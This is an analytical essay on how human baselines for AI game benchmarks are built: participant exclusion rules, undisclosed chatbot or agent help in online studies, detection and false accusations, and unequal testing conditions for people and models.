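In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied when people let an AI system answer questions for them. They received 293 submissions through Prolific and kept 240, excluding 18 people who failed comprehension checks and 35 who broke integrity rules, for instance by trying to access the solutions stored behind the web page. In a game baseline, excluding confused players would probably raise the average score, while excluding people who looked up the solutions would probably lower it.

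Manning and Horton recruited 4,500 people and kept 4,249. They removed those who failed the first attention check, ran out of time, or chose a number the game didn't allow. With about three players per game, even this small loss could leave some games with no players, and the final data cover 1,490 of the 1,500 games.

| Study | Before exclusions | Removed | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
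| Biswas and colleagues | 293 | 53 | 240 | 18.1% |
| Manning and Horton | 4,500 | 251 | 4,249 | 5.6% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1,829 | 71 | 1,758 | 3.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 424 | 4 | 420 | 0.9% |
| Warrier and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 517 | Unknown |

A low share of exclusions doesn't necessarily mean that the participants were careful. Xu and colleagues required an approval rate of only 80%, compared with 90% for Biswas and colleagues, yet removed far fewer people. This may be because their participants came from a specially screened pool, but their attention checks were also simple questions unrelated to the task. Cohen and colleagues didn't record data from people who failed the checks at the start, so their figure leaves those people out.

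### How exclusion moves a baseline

If 12 of 20 players solve a game, the success rate is 60%. If the researchers then exclude four of the players who failed, judging them inattentive, the rate rises to 75% (12 of 16). An agent that solves the game in 45% of its runs falls from 75% to 60% of the human baseline without any change in how it plays.

The effect of excluding players depends on whether they solved the game. If two of the four inattentive players had solved it, removing all four would leave ten solvers among 16 players, or 62.5%.

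Excluding participants can also change the median. If ten players score 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 and 200, the median is 70. Excluding the two players who scored zero raises it to 90, so an agent that scores 45 drops from 64% of the human median to 50%.

Whether the rise from 60% to 75% is a correction depends on how the four excluded players would have done if they had tried. If a proportion *q* of them would have solved the game, the success rate with everyone trying would be (12 + 4*q*) / 20. This equals 75% only if *q* is 75%, the same success rate as among the players who stayed. If only one of the four would have solved it, the true rate is 65%, and excluding them overstates it by ten points. If none would have, the original 60% was right, and if all four would have, the true rate is 80%.

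Excluding participants for carelessness assumes that carelessness is unrelated to ability. This is plausible for someone distracted by a doorbell, but less so for someone who stopped trying because the game was too hard. Players often give up for that reason, so a rule that removes everyone who gives up will remove many of the weakest players.

Whether to exclude careless players also depends on the claim the baseline is meant to support. Researchers have good reason to remove them when measuring what people can do when they try. They should keep them if they want to know how people typically perform for ordinary pay, because lapses are part of typical performance.

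### Why researchers should fix the rules in advance

Researchers who choose exclusion rules after seeing the scores can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding rule that moves the baseline in the direction they want. The makers of a benchmark may prefer a high human baseline, since it makes their test look easy for people and hard for AI, while a company whose model is close to human level would benefit from a low one. Even honest researchers can bias the baseline, because someone who expects people to do well will look harder for faults in the sessions that went badly.

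A preregistration, a dated plan filed before data collection, limits this freedom. Manning and Horton preregistered their exclusion rules. After the experiment, they discovered that they had miscounted the possible games, so the total in their plan was wrong, and they explain the discrepancy in the paper. Researchers can still correct mistakes or respond to surprises, as long as readers can see what changed.

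A plan to drop the lowest fifth of scores would bias a baseline even if the researchers filed it before collecting any data. For example, 20 equally able players might all try hard, each with a 60% chance of solving the game. If 12 solve it and the researchers drop four of the eight who failed, the baseline rises from 60% to 75%.

An exclusion rule can also depend on the score indirectly, as ARC-AGI-3's minimum of 30 actions does. Researchers can check for this by looking at the scores of the people each rule removes. If those people succeeded about as often as everyone else, removing them makes little difference to the success rate. If nearly all of them failed, carelessness may have caused the failures, or the rule may simply have selected people who failed. Researchers need other evidence, such as replays, to tell which.

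Selecting participants before they play is safer than excluding them afterwards. Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly for a short first study, then inviting only those who gave good data to the main one. For a game baseline, the first study could use an unrelated task, so that nobody's game scores affect whether they are included. The baseline would still describe only people conscientious enough to pass the first study, who may be better than average at puzzles.

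### Models have failed runs too

AI models can also waste attempts by repeating a useless move or giving an answer that the software can't read, and researchers seldom remove such runs. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 scores zero on any level it doesn't complete, but the human baseline for a level excludes people who didn't complete it. Warrier and colleagues ran each model only once per problem because of the cost, so a single bad run counted in full. A critic can reasonably object that these studies compare the better human attempts with unfiltered model runs.

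Researchers have a good reason to treat a participant's boredom differently from a model's lapses. The lapses are part of what they are testing, since anyone who uses the model will have to put up with them, whereas the boredom may come from doing a dull task for a small fee. But exclusion rules also remove participants who misread instructions or give up on hard problems. People do these things at work too, so leaving out those failures makes people look more reliable than they are.

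The objection is correct whenever researchers exclude a kind of failure on one side and count it on the other. Suppose a model solves a game in 12 of 20 runs and fails four of the others because it gets stuck in a loop. Of 20 human players, 12 also solve the game, and four fail because they weren't paying attention. If the researchers exclude only those four people, the human success rate rises from 60% to 75%, and the model appears to be 15 points behind.

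Researchers should apply the same exclusion standard to people and AI models. If the claim is about ability, they can remove lapses from both groups or repeat the attempts. If it is about typical performance, they should keep all the lapses. For either kind of claim, a lost connection or a crashed browser is a reason to discard an attempt, whoever was playing. Manning and Horton discarded invalid answers from both people and AI models, although fewer than one in 1,000 of the models' answers were invalid.

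### Reporting both results

Researchers should publish the baseline with and without exclusions, along with the number of people each rule removed and how those people scored. This requires them to keep the data of people who fail the checks, with their consent, instead of ending the session and recording nothing. Biswas and colleagues took a similar approach to participants who gave inconsistent estimates of an AI system's accuracy. They preregistered a strict, a lenient and a mixed way of handling those estimates to see whether the choice affected the results.

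An agent that solves the example game in 90% of its runs beats the human baseline with or without the exclusions, so readers don't need to decide whether the four players were careless. An agent that solves it in 68% of its runs beats the full group's 60% but not the 75% for the group without those four players. Researchers could rank that agent above or below people only by judging the four players' effort, so they should report that the comparison is too close to call.

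## Checking that a person played unaided

A participant can pass every attention check and still let a chatbot choose their moves. This is a worse problem for a human baseline than for most research, because the baseline then partly measures the kind of system it is meant to be compared with.

Suppose people playing alone solve a game 60% of the time, an AI model solves it 90% of the time, and a proportion *p* of participants follow the model's suggestions. The measured human success rate is then 60(1 − *p*) + 90*p* percent. If one participant in ten follows the model, the rate rises to 63% and the model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 27. If eight in ten do, the rate is 84% and the lead is six points. The measured gap is always (1 − *p*) times the true gap, so people and AI look more alike than they are, whichever is better at the game. If the model is worse than people, following it lowers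 the human baseline.

Real participants won't follow the formula exactly. Someone who combines a chatbot's advice with their own judgement may beat both the model and the unaided players, while someone who waits for advice in a fast game may do worse than either. So even if researchers know how many people had help, they can't simply subtract its effect.

### Kinds of outside help

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can affect a study. These include partial mediation, where a participant uses a model for some of the work, and full delegation, where an AI agent completes the whole study.

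For games, it helps to divide partial mediation into help with wording and advice on what to do. A chatbot that translates the instructions or tidies a written comment hardly affects a score, and may even prevent a failure caused by misreading the tutorial. Advice on the next move replaces the reasoning the game tests. The two can overlap, since someone who asks a chatbot to translate the rules may also get strategy tips.

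To delegate the whole task, a participant needs a browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages, clicks and types without a person's help. The participant then supplies only the account, and the score recorded as human is entirely the agent's.

A person who plays again under a second account, even without AI help, has already seen the games, so the second attempt isn't first-run play, and the baseline counts that person twice. Some false accounts are part of organised fraud. *Data Quality in Online Crowdsourced Surveys* mentions US federal indictments over schemes that paid people to impersonate survey takers.

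Rilla and colleagues also describe spillover, in which people behave differently because they suspect that AI is involved, even when it isn't. This is mainly a risk in games with opponents, such as those in M3-BENCH.

### The Xu and Malkin experiments

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared AI use across platforms and tested ways to reduce it. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy, with both multiple-choice and open questions. Everyone had an approval rate above 98%. There were five conditions:

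| Platform | Survey | Participants | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk | 5 minutes, copy and paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

In the first four conditions, the researchers suspected anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI.

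The difference between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be due to chance, and the approval-rate filter evidently did little to prevent it. Coordinated accounts may explain some of it, since 40.8% of participants in the basic MTurk survey had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. MTurk has since closed, so researchers cannot assume that the 83.7% applies to any platform they can use today.

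The request not to use AI came with a promise that participants had to agree to. The number of suspected AI users fell from four to none, but this could easily be chance. If the true rate had been 5%, a group of 50 would still have contained no AI users about 8% of the time. The request is still worth including because it takes almost no effort, makes the rule clear, and doesn't reveal that the study will compare participants with AI.

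Disabling copy and paste had a less encouraging result. The 27.5% figure is much lower than 83.7%, but the two are hard to compare because the usual rules depended on copying and pasting, so Xu and Malkin had to judge these responses by hand. In the same group, 31.4% said they had used AI, and 29.4% gave useless responses, such as "yes" to an open question. Some people may have replaced AI answers with careless ones. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use.

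The researchers had no independent record of who had used AI. All 150 Prolific participants denied using it, including the five whom the rules flagged. Either all five lied or the rules wrongly flagged at least one of them. Without such a record, it is also hard to learn what AI users are like. Only 67.4% of suspected users answered a comprehension check correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the chatbots that the researchers tried got it right. But 41 of the 46 suspected users in the first four conditions came from MTurk, so the gap may be a difference between platforms rather than an effect of AI.

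### How common assistance is

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because people copy text for many reasons. In the main study, which had several safeguards, 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

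Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had observed AI-generated responses. This doesn't mean that 44% of participants use AI, since a researcher needs to have seen only one case, and those worried about the problem may have been more likely to answer. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

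The best evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members who used the chatbot at least weekly, and matched the times of their messages with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used an AI model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. Although 68.4% of these members had used it for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over time. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions.

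The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these people also used other AI services whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, since the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. Still, 1% is a much better starting point than 45%, because the study observed behaviour across more than 127,000 studies instead of inferring it from one survey.

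At that rate, a game with ten players has about a 10% chance of including at least one who had help. If 8% of players had help, the share Xu and Malkin suspected in their basic Prolific survey, the chance is 57%. An average over all kinds of studies may also underestimate how often people get help in a game that a chatbot can easily play. Sehgal and colleagues found assistance more often in longer and better-paid submissions. This is a reason to be careful with large performance bonuses, though it doesn't prove that higher pay leads people to get help.

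Full delegation seems rarer still, though researchers disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like scripts than modern AI. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents can complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detector.

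*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports far higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But failing a test doesn't prove that a participant is an AI agent. People at home may fail more often than people in a laboratory because they are more distracted. The results are therefore stronger evidence of large differences between platforms than of the number of agents on them.

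Some commercial agents refuse to take part in surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three of them on their survey, 270 times in total. Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed seven of 30. Agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Clearly asking participants not to use AI, and then asking directly whether they did, is therefore useful against agents as well as people, at least while developers keep training agents to follow such requests and answer truthfully.

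### What carries over from surveys to games

All these studies mainly cover surveys, where a chatbot can write a plausible answer to almost any question. A game responds to what the player does, so how useful a chatbot is depends on how long the game waits for input and how easily the player can describe the game.

It is hard to use a chatbot's help while playing AI GameStore because each session lasts only 120 seconds. Ying and colleagues had to pause the games while the models thought, and many models took at least 20 minutes over a game that people finished in two. A person playing in real time can't wait for a model's advice on each move. The time limit also partly protects the slower puzzle games, although asking a chatbot one quick question about the goal might still help. Researchers should make sure that participants can't use the pause function intended for the models.

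AutumnBench is more exposed to outside help because players can explore for as long as they like, and one type of test ends with a choice of six pictures. Step-by-step advice is impractical, though, since the grids update three to eight times a second. In the results Warrier and colleagues published, people outperformed all five models tested on every type of problem, so advice from those models would probably have lowered a participant's score if it had any effect. If the study were repeated today, advice might raise scores instead, since newer models could be better than the average participant.

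Turn-based games give players as much time as they want between moves, so a participant could consult a chatbot before each one. ARC-AGI-3 would be vulnerable to this if researchers tested people on it online, especially now that agents can finish its public games in far fewer moves than first-time players. The participant would still have to explain a visual puzzle to the chatbot, which takes some effort.

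Text games make it especially easy to get help from a chatbot. Learn2Play Bench describes each situation in words and lists the valid actions, which is almost ideal input for a chatbot. Li and colleagues take the human score from the best student record on each game, so one student with a good chatbot could set it. The main paper describes no check for AI use. The narrow human lead depends on the students having played unaided, which they may all have done.

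### What platforms check

Prolific's identity checks establish who owns an account. After registration, it uses occasional face scans to catch people who share or sell accounts. Prolific gives members one hour to begin a check and another to complete it, according to *Why have I been asked to recheck my identity?* Anyone who misses the deadline can't enter new studies until they repeat all the verification steps.

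These checks make duplicate accounts and fully automated accounts much harder to maintain. But the face scans happen only outside studies, so they can't show who is playing a particular game or what is open in another window.

Prolific also offers two checks that run during a study, one for signs that an agent is operating the browser and one for signs that a person is using AI to write answers. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) tested the agent check on 125 people and 125 runs by five agents, and the check classified every one correctly. With no errors among 125 people, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2 or 3%. Ordinary attention checks were much less useful, since agents passed 68% of them and people 86%. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged nearly one person in three.

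Neither of Prolific's checks suits a typical game study. Both work with surveys built in the Qualtrics software, while most researchers run games on their own websites. Prolific also promises to refund twice the cost of any participant flagged as an agent, but only for Qualtrics studies that use the agent check. The check for AI-written answers covers only open text questions, and a game may have none. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

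Asking a question about a video before the game may be a practical alternative. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the study by Celebi and colleagues, in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. Such a check would catch many agents, but not a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot how to play.

Researchers can also log when a player leaves the game window, but this is weak evidence on its own. In Xu and Malkin's survey, frequent tab switching identified suspected AI users with 79.9% accuracy. Only 46 of the 199 participants were suspected, so classifying everyone as a non-user would have been 76.9% accurate.

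### False accusations and lost pay

Researchers often act on weak evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues found that, of 44 researchers who had observed AI-generated responses, 38.6% had rejected submissions, 38.6% had blocked workers, and 15.9% had withheld payment. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, at 63.6% each. Yet the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although this difference could be due to chance.

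AI detectors can be worse than human judgement. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four language models to identify AI-generated answers in surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The best model wrongly flagged an average of 6% of the answers, and the worst flagged 42%.

Even a good detector produces many false accusations when few people use AI. Prolific reports that its check for AI-written answers catches 78.9% of them and wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions involve AI, matching the rate from Sehgal and colleagues. The check would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,900, so about 43% of the flagged submissions would be genuine. Prolific reports that 98.7% of its flags are correct, but AI-written answers must have been far more common in the test behind that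 figure.

Researchers checking for outside help in a game are likely to suspect the best players. Someone who pauses for a minute and then solves a puzzle in very few moves may have asked a chatbot or thought it through. If researchers exclude such players, they remove strong human results and make AI look better by comparison.

A participant who is wrongly rejected loses the fee and has a lower approval rate. Rilla and colleagues warn that honest people who are repeatedly misjudged may stop trusting researchers and put in less effort. More logging can reduce such mistakes, but it intrudes on every participant. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, mouse activity and IP addresses, and told participants so in the consent form. They consider screen recording a last resort. For most games, recording the moves and when the player left the window should be enough.

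### Paying everyone and excluding only the data

Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including any they suspected of cheating. This policy lets researchers running a baseline exclude doubtful plays without proving that anyone cheated. It also makes honest answers more likely, because participants can admit to using AI without losing money. If 1% of 115 players had help and each earned $8, researchers would spend only about $9 on plays they couldn't use.

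The obvious objection is that people who break the rules get paid, but Sehgal and colleagues found that this already happens almost every time. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, they paid for all 60 assisted submissions on which they had made a decision. So the threat of rejection currently deters hardly anyone, and researchers who do reject work risk punishing people who followed the rules.

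Platforms are better placed to act because they can combine evidence from many studies. A pattern across 50 submissions is much stronger evidence than one odd result. AI use is also concentrated among a few members, so removing them would reduce it greatly. Without the heaviest 5% of users, Sehgal and colleagues' rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Researchers can pay the fee and still report strong suspicions to the platform, provided the accused person can appeal.

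Researchers should treat players suspected of having had help like inattentive players. They should set the exclusion rule before collecting data, as Northeastern University's *Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) advises, and publish the baseline with and without the suspected cases.

### Whether supervision is worth the cost

Testing in person is the most reliable way to prevent AI use, if staff watch the players or supply computers that run only the game. Xu and Malkin ran a pilot with 88 student volunteers in a controlled setting and saw no one browse other websites, which was common among online participants. A supervised video call is a cheaper option, but it takes staff time and lets a stranger see into the participant's home.

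An hour of play costs roughly eight to nine times as much in person as online. The risk of AI use alone can't justify moving a whole study like AI GameStore to a testing centre, because its games leave players little time to get advice. The case for in-person testing is much stronger for long turn-based or text games in which models match or beat people, especially if the result depends on a few top scores.

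A small supervised group may be enough to check an online baseline. On the same cost assumptions, 30 people playing nine games each would cost about $6,900 before bonuses and supply about 270 plays. That is too few to detect help given to 1% of players, but enough to reveal a large effect. Ideally, the researchers would recruit everyone from the same city and assign them at random to play at home or under supervision. Otherwise, scores might differ only because people who will travel to a testing centre play differently from people who won't.

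## Whether people and agents faced the same task

Even a baseline from careful, unaided players can mislead if the agent played under different conditions. Conditions are comparable when no difference in what people and agents received could explain the gap between their scores. Researchers need to check the instructions, how the game was displayed, the controls, the time allowed, the number of attempts, earlier practice, tools and prior experience. The conditions don't have to be identical, and often can't be, because a person looks at a screen and a language model processes tokens.

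### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a person or machine is capable of, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Performance also depends on such things as eyesight, memory and awkward controls, so a low score is evidence of low competence only if nothing else held the test-taker back. Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits them.

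Unequal conditions can make people look worse than they are. Kang and colleagues tested people on 96 questions from V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures. Even when participants read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they chose correctly between two answers only 60.6% of the time, not far above chance. V*'s creators had reported 98.95% for people on the full benchmark. On one question, 13 of the 14 text-generating models answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did under any viewing condition. The likely reason is that participants couldn't zoom in, so the details were too small to see. Someone who took 60.6% as a measure of human ability would wrongly conclude that AI had overtaken people at finding details.

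The game studies also gave people and models different conditions, some of which favoured the people and some the models:

| Condition | AI GameStore | AutumnBench | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | People: moving game. Models: screenshots | People: moving coloured grid. Models: lists of colour names | People: coloured grid. Models: the grid as text |
| Time | People: two minutes in real time. Models: two minutes of play, with a pause every second | People: the grid moves on without them. Models: no time limit | People: up to 30 minutes a game. Models: a limit on moves |
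| Attempts | One per person, three runs per model | One per person, one run per model | One per person, one run per model |
| Notes and tools | Models kept notes and could use tools where supported | Models kept notes | People: no scratch pad or code. Models: notes, but no added tools by default |

### Pausing the game for the model

People played AI GameStore's games at 60 frames a second. The models couldn't keep up, so Ying and colleagues paused the game after every second of play. During each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and its own notes. It then chose which keys to press in each of the next five intervals of 0.2 seconds. After 120 rounds, it had played for two minutes of game time, like the people, but had taken 12 to 18 times as long. (The paper's introduction says 15 to 20 times.)

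The pauses gave models 12 to 18 seconds to plan each second of play, while a person had to decide as the obstacle approached. But a model had to commit to a full second of key presses without seeing their effects, whereas a person would see a mistake and correct it. In a game like Flappy Bird, where the player taps to keep a bird in the air, one bad tap in the first of the five intervals can make the other four useless.

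Ying and colleagues checked whether slow reactions explained the models' low scores. Three of them had rated every game from 0 to 5 for how much precise, well-timed movement it required. On games rated 2 or lower, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games, the models averaged between 5.9% and 8.2% of the human median, compared with about 4.7% to 8.3% on all 100 games. If reaction speed had been the main problem, the gap should have narrowed much more, so this is good evidence that the models mostly failed for other reasons.

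The check doesn't rule out other faults in the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% on the ten public games in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.9% in the standard harness. Ying and colleagues present this as evidence that the software around a model matters. It may well matter, but they also changed the model, so the two effects can't be separated.

The models' extra thinking time made their losses to people more convincing, but it would make a win less convincing, because choosing good moves while the game is paused doesn't show that a model could choose them in time. Han and colleagues compared their agent with the same real-time human scores, so readers need to know how long the agent had to think.

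### Moving pictures and lists of colours

AutumnBench gave people a tutorial and a moving coloured grid. Warrier and colleagues gave the models written instructions and each grid as rows of colour names, with no time limit. Most grids were 16 by 16, so a model usually had to read 256 colour names at each step. A person can see a red block slide left, while a model has to work this out by comparing two lists. The model also has the advantage of getting the exact position of every cell and never missing a step.

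The wording of the prompt affected the models' scores, but people scored well above the models with every version that Warrier and colleagues tried, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They didn't test the effect of the display, which they could have done by giving some people the lists of colour names or by pausing the grid until each person moved.

The interface also complicates the paper's explanation for the gap. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people explore better because they treat waiting and resetting as experiments, while models concentrate on clicks and arrow keys. But the software recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing, whereas a model had to choose to wait. The evidence on resets is stronger because both people and models had to choose to reset. People used the reset in all 43 worlds, while Claude 4 Sonnet never used it in 31 of them. But people saw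 a reset button, while models saw the reset as an entry in a list of commands. Of the three published example prompts, only the one for spotting a rule change adds that the model can reset at any time.

It is also unclear how much of their history the models could see. Warrier and colleagues write that they gave each model its full history at every step, but in their published prompts they tell the model that it can see only the most recent states.

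People also had more practice. By their fifth problem, participants had already used the same interface four times, whereas the models got one problem at a time. ARC-AGI-3's participants likewise played several games in a session and could learn what to expect from a first level. Limiting people to their first run of a game prevents practice at that game, but not at the general format. Researchers could estimate the effect of this practice by comparing people's first games with their last, if they had randomised the order.

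### ARC-AGI-3's shared interface

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to giving people and agents the same task. ARC Prize's testing policy aims for "the exact same testing procedure" for both. Neither gets an explanation of the rules, and both have the same actions, which people take using buttons and keys. Neither had an explicit reason to use fewer moves, since the human bonus didn't depend on the number of moves and models aren't told how they will be scored.

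Games are still displayed differently to people and agents. Battleday and colleagues rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The same model had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's official ranking at launch. This suggests that reading the grids was part of the difficulty. But some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions couldn't keep all of their logic and may have been easier.

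People and agents also played under different limits. To save money, the ARC Prize Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the typical human number of moves on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this hardly affects the score, because such a slow solution would score almost nothing. But an agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so an agent that is stopped can't attempt the later levels. People had a time limit but no limit on moves, so someone who struggled on the second level could still finish the game.

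Even small changes to the conditions people play under may affect how many moves they make. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Prolific members played the same public games after a tutorial on the controls, with instructions to think aloud in detail rather than finish quickly. Their 144 successful games took an average of about 950 moves, compared with about 685 per game in the official baseline. Thinking aloud may have led people to use more moves, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The first is an average, which slow players can raise, and the second is the sum of mid-ranking results from each level. The mix of games may also differ.

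### Whether to bar specialised harnesses

When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it barred harnesses from the official ranking and created a separate community ranking for them. It argued that a harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the games, so the score partly measures human ingenuity. People had solved the games without preparation or tools, and the Foundation wanted to test whether models could do the same.

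It supported the rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

The Foundation concluded that success with a harness doesn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar games, and these results support that. It also concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough and that the interface wasn't holding it back. This second conclusion is harder to accept because the Duke harness let the model write Python code to search and transform its record of the game, so the model may have relied on the code for some of its perception. Results from one game also can't establish whether the conclusion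 holds for the others.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued against the official setup, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past grids, in games that take people hundreds of moves. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

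OpenAI's objection is strong because people remember why they made their last move. The official setup did preserve some of the model's memory, since anything it wrote in its reply carried over to the next turn. But a person who could recall earlier thoughts only from brief notes would probably play worse too.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet partly accepted the objection. He still rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if AI companies use different settings, but considered it tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

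In that article's headline comparison, OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games, while the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 appears to be for private ones. It is also unclear which set is harder, because the Foundation calls the public games easier in *ARC-AGI-3*, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the private games it uses to test commercial models.

ARC Prize now reports two official conditions. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, and the Provider Adapter harness also uses the model provider's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter on the same private games.

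This is a sensible compromise. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the other is probably better for comparing a model with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves, though a model's exact record of its reasoning is better than human memory. But people at the testing centre didn't have tools for writing and running code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness with such tools, where it wrote its own maze solvers and planners, and rightly attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

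A specialised harness can still show what a model is capable of. In *Schema*, GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all 183 public levels with 63% of the human baseline's moves, although OpenAI's improved setup had scored only 38.3% on the same 25 games. The model could therefore do better than its low scores suggested. But harness designers can study the public games, so only a test on private games could show how much of the improvement would carry over.

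### Whether lifelong experience is an unfair advantage

People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this helps. The researchers built a simple platform game and recruited people online to play versions with different graphics. In the original, players could recognise familiar things such as ladders and enemies. Other versions replaced these with plain coloured blocks, or filled the screen with patterns so that nothing stood out as an object. People took about two minutes to finish the original, but more than 20 minutes when the researchers removed most of these clues. General assumptions were especially important, such as that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

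A fast human player may therefore be using old knowledge as well as learning quickly. Current models aren't beginners either, because their training data include a vast amount of writing about the world and about games. This weakens the objection that the comparison is unfair to an agent that has never climbed a ladder or run away from anything.

Whether people's experience is an unfair advantage depends on what researchers claim. Ying and colleagues want to measure how well AI copes with games that people design for each other. Knowing what a ladder is for is part of that ability, so removing this knowledge would be a mistake. If researchers instead claim that people learn faster than AI from the same evidence, experience is a confounding factor, because people start out knowing more of the answer.

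ARC-AGI-3 excludes some of the knowledge people bring to games and keeps the rest. Its games have no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green meaning "go", but they do use objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. This removes much of the advantage of a particular culture or education. But Dubey and colleagues found that knowledge about objects matters a great deal to human players, so the games still suit the way people see the world. The human scores therefore measure how efficiently people learn when their basic assumptions are correct, and can't show how efficiently they would learn without those assumptions.

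Researchers could measure how much prior knowledge helps people by testing people and agents on the original and a disguised version of each game, with different players for each version. If the disguise slowed people down to the agents' level, prior knowledge would explain most of the gap. If people stayed well ahead, faster learning would be a better explanation. AI GameStore's tools for making game variants could make this test fairly easy to run.

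### How rarely researchers report the conditions

Readers can judge whether conditions were comparable only if researchers describe them. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, just one of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline stated a time limit, and just one gave the screen resolution. The audit covered only questions about images, so game studies may report their conditions more often, but they also have more conditions to report.

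In Kang and colleagues' own experiment, viewing conditions alone changed human accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on one benchmark. For questions that originally had more than two options, restoring all the options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. The researchers recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and either letting people zoom in or stating that the display limited their scores.

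*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, covers the AI as well as the human baseline. It calls for the exact version of the model, the number of runs, results under alternative conditions, and the methods used to get good results from both the model and the people. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

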